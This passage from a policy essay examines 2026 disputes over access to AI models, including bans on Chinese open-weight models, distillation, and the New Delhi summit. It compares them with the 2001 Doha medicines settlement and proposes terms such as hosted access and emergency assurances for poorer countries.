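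An American official could say that this is consistent, because the United States opposes heavy regulation for everyone. On 2 September all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding, US-backed principles for light regulation. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), issued the same day, opens with productivity and economic growth. The charge of inconsistency is stronger when it concerns control over models, because the US government trusts companies to regulate themselves but did not trust two of them to choose who tested their products.

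### Whether safety is a cover for protecting business

The suspicion that American companies use safety to hold back competitors intensified in July 2026. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and reports suggested that officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open* reported that Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, said hundreds of companies would collapse immediately under a ban and that Anthropic would benefit, because the survivors would have to pay for its models.

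Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated" such a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. He argued that it would do nothing to stop criminals or terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of capable models, open or closed.

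Chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sells to American government and defence customers. The firm argues that Anthropic objects to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands, which may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument". This goes a little too far, since people can reasonably think that some governments would use the same model more dangerously than others, though a Chinese official has no reason to accept that judgement.

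Mandatory testing is more even-handed because it would bind Anthropic too. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the worry that only big companies could afford the tests. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it.

Microsoft, Meta and other companies joined Nvidia in signing its letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that a developer loses control of such a model on release, but argued that openness lets more people find and repair its flaws. Amodei doubts that openness always favours defenders, because a capable model might help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas a defence would take years to deliver.

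Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest, including Nvidia, which profits when more companies run their own models. Anthropic had also made a version of its opponents' case a month earlier, in June. When the government cut off Anthropic's models, The Next Web noted, the company objected that other models already had the same capability. None of this is evidence of how dangerous Kimi K3 is. Tests can help assess the danger, whatever the testers' employers hope to gain.

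### China warns of danger and rejects American rules

China has publicly accepted that advanced AI could be very dangerous. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and warned that AI carried risks and that a few countries and companies could monopolise it.

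Chinese officials do not accept that Washington should decide what counts as a danger. When three American agencies issued their advisory on distillation in September 2026, China's commerce ministry called it further evidence of American technological hegemony and of an attempt to monopolise computing power. Chen and Li also mentioned Britain's exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests, and quoted unnamed experts who thought mistrust between countries could damage safety testing.

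A government can believe that AI needs testing and still not want its main rival to run the tests. China also has a commercial reason to object, because its developers have won many users by publishing models that American companies would keep closed. Outsiders can test those models without anyone's permission, but usually only after release, when it is too late to hold back a dangerous one.

### New Delhi's turn towards access

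The summit in New Delhi, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Twenty-eight governments had signed the Bletchley text. The New Delhi Declaration, which the United States and China both signed, had 92 signatories by March 2026, according to a policy brief from the South Centre.

The declaration has seven themes, including the sharing of AI resources, economic growth, workers' skills, and "secure and trusted AI". Alongside it, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to study how people use AI in practice and to test how well their models work in more languages and cultures. At the summit, the UN secretary-general called for a $3 billion fund to give poorer countries training, data and affordable computing power.

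This agenda stems from the complaint that poorer countries have had no say. *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, quotes Carme Artigas, who co-chaired a UN advisory body on AI, as calling the exclusion of non-western views from AI frameworks a "new way of techno-colonialism". The editorial gives examples of tools that work worse outside the West, such as medical software that is less reliable for some ethnic groups. Wrong diagnoses are a safety problem too, but a test for bioweapons knowledge will not detect them. Part of the complaint is therefore about which dangers rich countries take seriously.

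The United States was also pushing safety down the agenda, so this complaint alone may not explain the shift. Washington had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, and signed in New Delhi after governments agreed on wording that favours "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, observes that this wording matches the Trump administration's position. The text was vague enough to satisfy both poorer countries, which wanted more access, and the United States, which wanted fewer rules.

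### The American start-ups' appeal

The most organised defence of access in 2026 came from inside the United States. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to the administration asking it not to ban Chinese open-weight models. The signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Press reports put the number of start-ups at nearly 200, while the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 counted 179 in *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026).

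A Chinese translation of the letter appears in 新浪网's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026). The start-ups argued that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors went on using the same models. They did not ask for a free-for-all:

- Developers should be free to publish a model unless the government can show that publication itself adds substantial risk and that narrower safeguards would fail.
- Government agencies and critical infrastructure could face stricter rules on models that a foreign adversary controls.
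- The government should stop model theft, credential fraud and large-scale unauthorised extraction, but protect authorised training and legitimate research.
- Every control should have a stated purpose, a way of measuring its results and a date for review.

The start-ups were therefore willing to see the government punish the conduct Anthropic alleges against Moonshot, as long as they could keep using Moonshot's models.

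How much American start-ups depend on Chinese models is uncertain. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of them build on Chinese models. 虎嗅网 gives the same figure only for open-source AI start-ups pitching to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The start-ups' own letter cites a survey of Y Combinator founders that found nearly half the companies ran most of their live products on open-weight models from any country. 新浪网 reports that Chinese models' share of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 46 per cent by mid-2026, but developers who shop around for cheap models are probably overrepresented there.

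Larger companies soon joined in. Nvidia's letter had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. A White House official dismissed the reports of a planned ban as speculation. No broad ban seems to have followed, but the letters may not be the reason, since the administration may never have intended one.

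People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) described the start-ups' letter as a vote of confidence in China's open-source AI and not merely a matter of commercial interest. The start-ups might disagree, since they had also asked for world-leading American open-weight models, which would give them less reason to use Chinese ones.

### Who might join a coalition

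Four groups have some reason to oppose American limits on access to AI. The table shows what each might gain from working with the others and what might draw it away.

| Group | What it wants | What it could contribute | What might draw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments of poorer countries | Computing power, training, models in their languages | Votes and moral standing | Offers from American companies |
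| China's government | Foreign markets and a say in the rules | Money and diplomatic support | A separate deal with Washington |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Users and chips | Cheap models | Higher profits from closed models |
| American start-ups | Cheap models for their products | Lobbying in Washington | Good American open-weight models |

These groups need one another less than the makers and buyers of generic drugs did in 2001. The American start-ups, for example, have no obvious need for African countries' votes at the UN.

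Separate deals are also easier to arrange. In New Delhi, the American delegation offered partners "sovereign" AI systems built with American technology. Around the same time, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, agreed to work with the American company Credo AI on managing AI risks in developing countries. It is also working with Cerebras, another American company, on a supercomputer project in India. Governments that can get computing power this way may see little point in a long fight over principles.

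### How conditions compare with 2001

Four of the conditions that helped the Doha coalition are easy to check against AI.

| Condition | Medicines in 2001 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A moral emergency | Millions of people with untreated HIV | No comparable harm from lack of access |
| A cheap supplier | Cipla, at $350 a patient per year | Chinese developers, whose models anyone can download |
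| Allies inside the United States | AIDS activists and aid groups | Start-ups and large technology companies |
| A forum with votes | The WTO, where a new trade round needed every member's consent | UN votes that bind nobody, and voluntary declarations |

The biggest difference from medicines is that AI has had no emergency comparable to the AIDS epidemic. A country without good AI may grow more slowly and have worse medical software, but campaigners cannot point to large numbers of people dying because they lack access to it. The AIDS epidemic was an argument for letting more people make the drugs, whereas an AI disaster would be an argument for restricting access if a freely available model caused it. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals in countries that could not get the best defensive models might be the exception, because it would support wider access.

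The AI coalition can get models more easily than the medicines coalition could get drugs, and this may weaken it. Governments had to fight for permission to buy Cipla's drugs where patents blocked them, but a university in Nairobi can download Kimi K3 today without any government negotiation. The university may not have the chips to run the model, but the Chinese developers are also short of chips.

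The American allies are richer and better organised than ACT UP was, but they are defending American businesses, while the AIDS activists were demanding help for patients abroad. Washington could satisfy the start-ups completely by letting them use Chinese models, which would gain an African government nothing.

Poorer countries also lack the leverage that the trade round gave them at Doha. The nearest equivalent in AI is global safety testing. If Amodei is right that testing cannot work without China, China has leverage. Countries with no advanced developers could make a testing agreement look more legitimate by joining it, but it would work nearly as well without them.

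### What votes and signatures reveal about support

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and about 70 of the 193 member states did not vote. The panel will assess research on AI's risks and benefits but has no power to regulate. A separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets governments discuss safety, human oversight and help for poorer countries.

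The vote is evidence that most governments want the UN to have a role that Washington would deny it. If anything, it suggests that they support safety norms, not that they have turned against them. In March the panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, as co-chair alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Countries that felt excluded from the earlier discussions were helping to build a body that studies the same dangers.

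Signatures are less informative, because a declaration that the United States, China and 90 others can all sign commits them to very little. The G20 principles had no dissenters. Nobody asked the signatories whether American conduct had changed their view of testing or of limits on dangerous models, and the Y Combinator survey covered only which models companies used.

Behaviour is a better guide when following a norm requires a sacrifice. A government might, for instance, refuse to restrict a dangerous model made in its own country and cite the June cut-off as its reason. Britain had a fair grievance in September and could have lost interest in testing American models, but its minister lobbied to get the tests back.

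## What a Doha-style compromise on AI could contain

Britain regained its early access to AI models by lobbying. A country without a well-funded testing institute has less to offer and would need a general rule. The medicines settlement suggests what such a rule might include. The table lists the settlement's provisions beside their nearest equivalents for AI.

| Part of the settlement | What it did for medicines | Nearest equivalent for AI |
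|---|---|---|
| Agreed reading of the rules | Confirmed that governments could license copies | One rule on distillation for companies everywhere |
| Right to act in an emergency | Let governments license a drug without negotiating first | A promise not to cut off essential services without warning |
| Delay for the poorest | Excused them from drug patents, now until 2033 | An exemption for small purchases of chips |
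| Supply to countries without factories | Let other countries export licensed copies | Models hosted abroad, and shared regional computers |
| Safeguards against diversion | Distinctive pills and published quantities | Identity checks and narrow permitted uses |

### One rule on copying

The Doha Declaration interpreted a treaty that already existed. Distillation has no such treaty, so governments would have to write a rule before anyone could reinterpret it. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, starts from the principle that developers should have a limited time to recover their investment. Guan, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, would treat five kinds of distillation differently:

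- A company may freely distil its own models, or another company's with permission.
- A company making a direct substitute for the original model needs a contract or a compulsory licence. Under the compulsory licence it pays a royalty based on usage for about one to three years, and nothing after that.
- A company that takes the model into a new field or adds functions pays nothing, provided the result is not a direct substitute.
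- Academics, auditors and safety researchers may distil for non-commercial purposes.
- Anyone who gets the answers by hacking or by evading access controls faces the full legal penalty.

*Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan's summary of the scheme, makes all the exemptions conditional on transparency, privacy and safety duties.

Guan acknowledges that an AI company has a weak moral claim against distillers if it trained its own model on other people's work without their consent. The framework would therefore have a single body collect royalties from AI companies for the creative works used in training and pass them to authors and artists. This answers the accusation of hypocrisy more directly than the Doha Declaration did, because AI companies could charge distillers but would also pay for the work they trained on.

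A royalty period of one to three years is long in AI, though much shorter than a 20-year patent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Without distilling anything, a competitor could match the original model with an eighth of the computing after two years and less than a twentieth after three. By the time competitors could distil the model for free, doing so would no longer be worth much, so the terms during the royalty period matter more.

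A licence to distil a model is also useless if the developer refuses access to it. A generic maker can start from a published patent, but a Chinese laboratory needs an account to query the model, and Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies. Guan's compulsory licence would therefore have to require developers to provide access, which Washington would probably resist more than the royalty-free period.

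The other side could also object that compulsory licences for medicines loosened a right that drug companies already had, whereas Guan's royalty would give AI companies a right to payment that they now lack. A short-term royalty would be milder than letting AI companies own their models' answers, which Sokhansanj opposes, and customers might prefer it to the kind of ban that raised prices in Sen and colleagues' economic model. But a distiller who now risks little more than a closed account has no reason to welcome a royalty unless the alternative is sanctions.

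Guan expects countries to set different terms, with a longer period of exclusivity in the United States, a shorter one in China, and little or none in many poorer countries. As with tiered pricing, products would move from countries with looser terms to those with stricter ones. A company could distil a model in a country where no royalty applied and release the result with open weights, which anyone in California could download.

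TRIPS already limits the copyright exceptions that may let AI companies train on books and articles without a licence. Since March 2026, a government has in principle been able to file a non-violation complaint on behalf of its publishers, arguing that another country's exception had frustrated their commercial expectations. *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That’s the Real Story*, a post on the blog KnowledgeGov, argues that the AI industry has not recognised this risk. If the post is right, American AI companies and Indian health officials both have a reason to want the ban on such complaints restored. They would be unusual allies, and drug companies would lobby against them. The threat is remote for now, since even according to the post, a case against the United States, Britain or the EU is unlikely soon.

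### A promise of access in an emergency

A government that overrides a drug patent can buy the drug from another manufacturer. Declaring an emergency helps much less when a government loses access to a closed AI model, because the model runs on servers abroad and no other supplier has a copy.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from competitors for more than three generations. Forceps became standard only after a Flemish surgeon showed a similar device in 1723 and published the details. A legal right to copy the forceps would have been of little use while the family kept the design secret.

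Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. An urgent need, such as for a drug during an epidemic, can override the owner's right to exclusive control. But they accept that AI may not yet be this necessary for many ordinary uses. A minister who wants AI to help with referral letters has a weaker case than one who wanted HIV drugs.

The equivalent of the emergency right would therefore have to be a promise from the government that can cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate assurances like those governments already use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement. They also want developers to keep serving certain users during a wider cut-off, such as national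 cybersecurity agencies and critical infrastructure operators in allied countries.

Such a promise has to allow for two emergencies at the same time. At Doha, ministers let each country decide what counted as an emergency at home. The United States would want the same freedom, and it could declare a newly discovered danger in an AI model an emergency while a hospital was relying on that model. A workable compromise would let officials restrict the dangerous ability immediately but require them to leave a safer version running. Anthropic had a new filter in place within three weeks of the June order, so this seems technically possible, at least for some dangers.

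### An exemption for the poorest countries

The least developed countries needed extra time under TRIPS because it would otherwise have obliged them to grant patents. American AI rules require very little of these countries, so a delay in applying them would help them little. Their larger problems are a lack of money, electricity and internet connections. Two billion people are still offline, according to figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite.

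An exemption for chips would be more useful. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips to run Kimi K3, whereas leading models are now trained on clusters of about 100,000. The United States could let each of the poorest countries buy 300 chips without a licence, enough to run several copies of a large open-weight model but far too few to train a rival to Claude. The danger is that the chips could be resold. A buyer who acquired the full allowance of 40 countries would have 12,000. That risk would justify occasional inspections, but not a long wait for each licence.

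### Sharing models, computers or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) considers three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished models, and the profits.

The best-known scheme for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they pass a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. The promise is easier to sign because it costs little while profits are far below the threshold, but a health ministry cannot count on the money when planning next year's budget.

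Cheaper access would help sooner. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. AI companies could charge less there, as many software companies do, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Dennis and colleagues also take seriously the objection that such schemes may be unnecessary, because prices are falling and people can download good models for free. This may well be right for individual users. But a hospital also needs to know that its model will still be running next month, and a lower price would not have kept Fable 5 available in June.

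Shared computing centres would make countries less dependent on others' promises. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, paid for partly by development banks. The centres would give priority to uses in the public interest, under published criteria and with independent review. That review would be an improvement on the system for medicines, where companies set the tiers alone.

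Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic centre for running models would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and recommend that small countries share one. Ten countries could build a $100 million centre for $10 million each. They would still need American or Chinese chips, and would have to agree on whose hospitals get priority when the centre is at capacity.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled sharing of computing power, data and algorithms, modelled on the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS. This precedent is discouraging because TRIPS requires rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed members, but does not oblige any company to do so.

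### The UN guidelines on AI in health

In July 2026 three UN agencies, the World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), presented joint guidance for companies that make medical AI. WIPO published it as *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026). Its chapter on access, *Commercialization pathways*, adapts several ideas from medicines.

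A compromise could include field-of-use licences, which cover only certain purposes or places. A developer could sell its software for reading chest X-rays to European hospitals itself and license a Kenyan company to offer the same software in East Africa. The developer could also charge poorer health systems less, or nothing in some humanitarian cases. If it hosts the software on its own computers, it can offer these terms without handing over the model. WIPO warns that hosting raises problems with patient data crossing borders, poor internet connections and continuity of service. It suggests versions that work offline, local data storage and clear commitments to keep the service running.

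These terms are sensible, but companies can ignore them because the guidance is non-binding, as Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* points out. The guidance's overview of licensing approaches covers voluntary and open-source licences but not compulsory ones. Drug companies offered voluntary licences partly because governments could otherwise issue compulsory ones, and medical AI companies face no similar threat.

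Some officials also want more than a discount. At the summit where the agencies presented the guidance, Habiba Mizouni, representing Tunisia's health ministry, said that Africa "must not be only a market for digital health solutions".

### A health ministry buys access to a frontier model

Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants one of the most capable closed models for 5,000 doctors and nurses in its public hospitals. They would use it to summarise records, check for dangerous drug combinations and draft referrals.

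The ministry could sign a contract with the developer or with a cloud company that resells the model, but neither could guarantee the service. According to ORF Middle East, the White House cited national security and a shortage of computing power when it blocked Anthropic's plan in spring 2026 to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who had bought Anthropic's models through cloud companies also lost access in the June shutdown. The ministry would therefore also need a published commitment from the US government to exempt registered health services from its restrictions, or at least to give them notice.

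The price would be manageable. Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 per person a month in early 2025. For 5,000 staff, that is $1.08 million a year, or $270,000 with a 75% discount. The developer could not cut the price indefinitely, because every answer uses computing power it could sell to others. Even at full price, the ministry would pay far less than the cost of its own computing centre.

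In return, the developer would want to know that its cheap accounts were not going to resellers. The ministry could accept these checks:

1. It registers each hospital and member of staff, and closes accounts when people leave.
2. The licence covers clinical and administrative work, and the developer blocks other requests, such as writing code to attack a network.
3. The developer monitors the volume and type of requests, without keeping patients' names.
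4. An independent body tests the model on local patients and in local languages before hospitals rely on it.

The second check would hinder distillers more than a cap on usage, which they can evade by spreading their requests over many accounts. A laboratory trying to copy a model's programming skill would learn little from referral letters. The fourth check protects patients more than the developer. It also fits *Voice and Access in AI*, which recommends combining wider access for developing countries with assurances about safety.

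The hardest part of the contract would be the conditions for ending it.

| Reason for cutting off access | Who decides | What the ministry could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital resells its accounts | The developer | Suspension of that hospital only |
| The developer retires the model | The developer | Six months' notice and a replacement at the same price |
| Somebody finds a dangerous flaw | The developer or the US government | A restricted version or an older model in the meantime |
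| The two governments fall out | The US government | An exemption for health services |

A company could accept the first two terms without anyone else's approval. The third needs officials' cooperation, but it would suit them because they could act quickly without shutting hospitals out. The ministry needs the last term most and is least likely to get it, since a government that wants to pressure another may not want to exempt anything valuable.

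The ministry should therefore keep a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing an open-weight model locally, with enough computers to run it, and regularly practising the switch. For some tasks a substitute might be the better choice. A ministry whose main problem is undiagnosed tuberculosis, for example, may have little need of Claude if it can use software from Qure.ai, an Indian company, that detects the disease in chest X-rays. WIPO reports that hospitals and screening programmes in more than 90 countries use Qure.ai's tools, for about 15 million patients a year.

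### Where the comparison with medicines is weakest

The developing countries at Doha had a treaty to interpret and votes that rich countries needed. The United States can change its export rules without other countries' votes, so the Commerce Department could publish an exemption for foreign health services next month and withdraw it just as quickly. The three-tier chip rule lasted only four months, whereas all WTO members would have to agree to undo the Doha Declaration. A contract that compensates a health ministry for a cut-off would be more durable than an exemption, though the money would not replace a model that staff were using when access ended.

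It is also impossible to recall a model once its parameters are public. A diverted shipment of pills treats a limited number of patients, but a leaked model file could be copied and used worldwide. This is a good reason to offer hosted access instead of the file. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes both options for a proposed American-led partnership. Users in member countries could reach a centrally hosted model, or licensed local companies could hold the parameters and adapt the model themselves. The second option gives countries more independence, but each additional copy increases the risk of theft. Companies that host models that are already public still have some control over their use, since few users own enough chips to run the largest ones. These companies can refuse to serve a criminal gang, but they can't stop a government from running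 a public model in its own data centre.

HIV drugs have no military use, but an AI model that finds flaws in hospital software can help people fix them or attack the hospital. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem. It paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology (ICT4Peace, 2026). In return, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. Most poor countries have no prospect of building a leading AI model, so they would have to offer something else, such as action against chip smugglers and account resellers.

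Attackers can still use AI when defenders are denied the best models. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware. A poor country could reasonably ask that its national cybersecurity agency be allowed to use a restricted model to check hospitals' systems, even if the hospitals could not use it.

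China is the biggest political obstacle to a similar compromise on AI. At Doha, American negotiators could present a concession as help for people with AIDS. That would be much harder if the main beneficiary were a military rival whose laboratories the White House accuses of copying American models. One answer is to leave China out of any agreement on access for poorer countries. The coalition would then lose its main supplier of cheap models, much as if India had stayed away from Doha. But China could still be useful from outside, because a ministry that could switch to a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 has some of the bargaining power that Indian generics gave Thailand.

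The rivalry between the United States and China may even make both more generous. Dennis and colleagues observe that Trump administration officials have wanted to promote American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Such generosity can come with conditions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates secured a huge American-backed computing project partly by accepting limits on its cooperation with China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also see competition between the two countries as a strong influence on who gets AI's benefits.

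### What each side would have to concede

Hosted access with safeguards against resale is the part most likely to work, because a company can offer it by contract and would lose little if a few accounts leaked. Shared computing centres also look realistic if development banks pay for them. The emergency promise is more important than either, but it depends on the US government.

The US government would have to give up its freedom to cut off foreign hospitals without notice or explanation. This is a small concession in military terms, since uses such as writing referral letters are not dangerous, but officials may fear that every other industry would ask for the same. AI companies would have to sell more cheaply to poor health systems and reserve computing power for them even when richer customers wanted it. If the companies also wanted payment from distillers, they would have to accept a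 regular system for paying authors.

Poorer countries would have to let a foreign company monitor how their hospitals used its model, and they would have to help catch resellers. Some would find this humiliating, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could coerce countries that depend on the benefits they share. Published criteria and an independent reviewer would reduce that risk, though a country would be safer still if it had its own substitute for the model.

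An agreement on distillation would require the largest concessions. China would have to close down the resellers and punish laboratories that used false identities. The United States would have to apply the same rule to its own companies and let Chinese companies buy access for permitted kinds of distillation. Chinese officials said at Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, so a ban on fraudulent accounts may be negotiable. But the United States would almost certainly not agree to make Anthropic sell Claude to Moonshot, and without that access China would gain little from Guan's compulsory licence.
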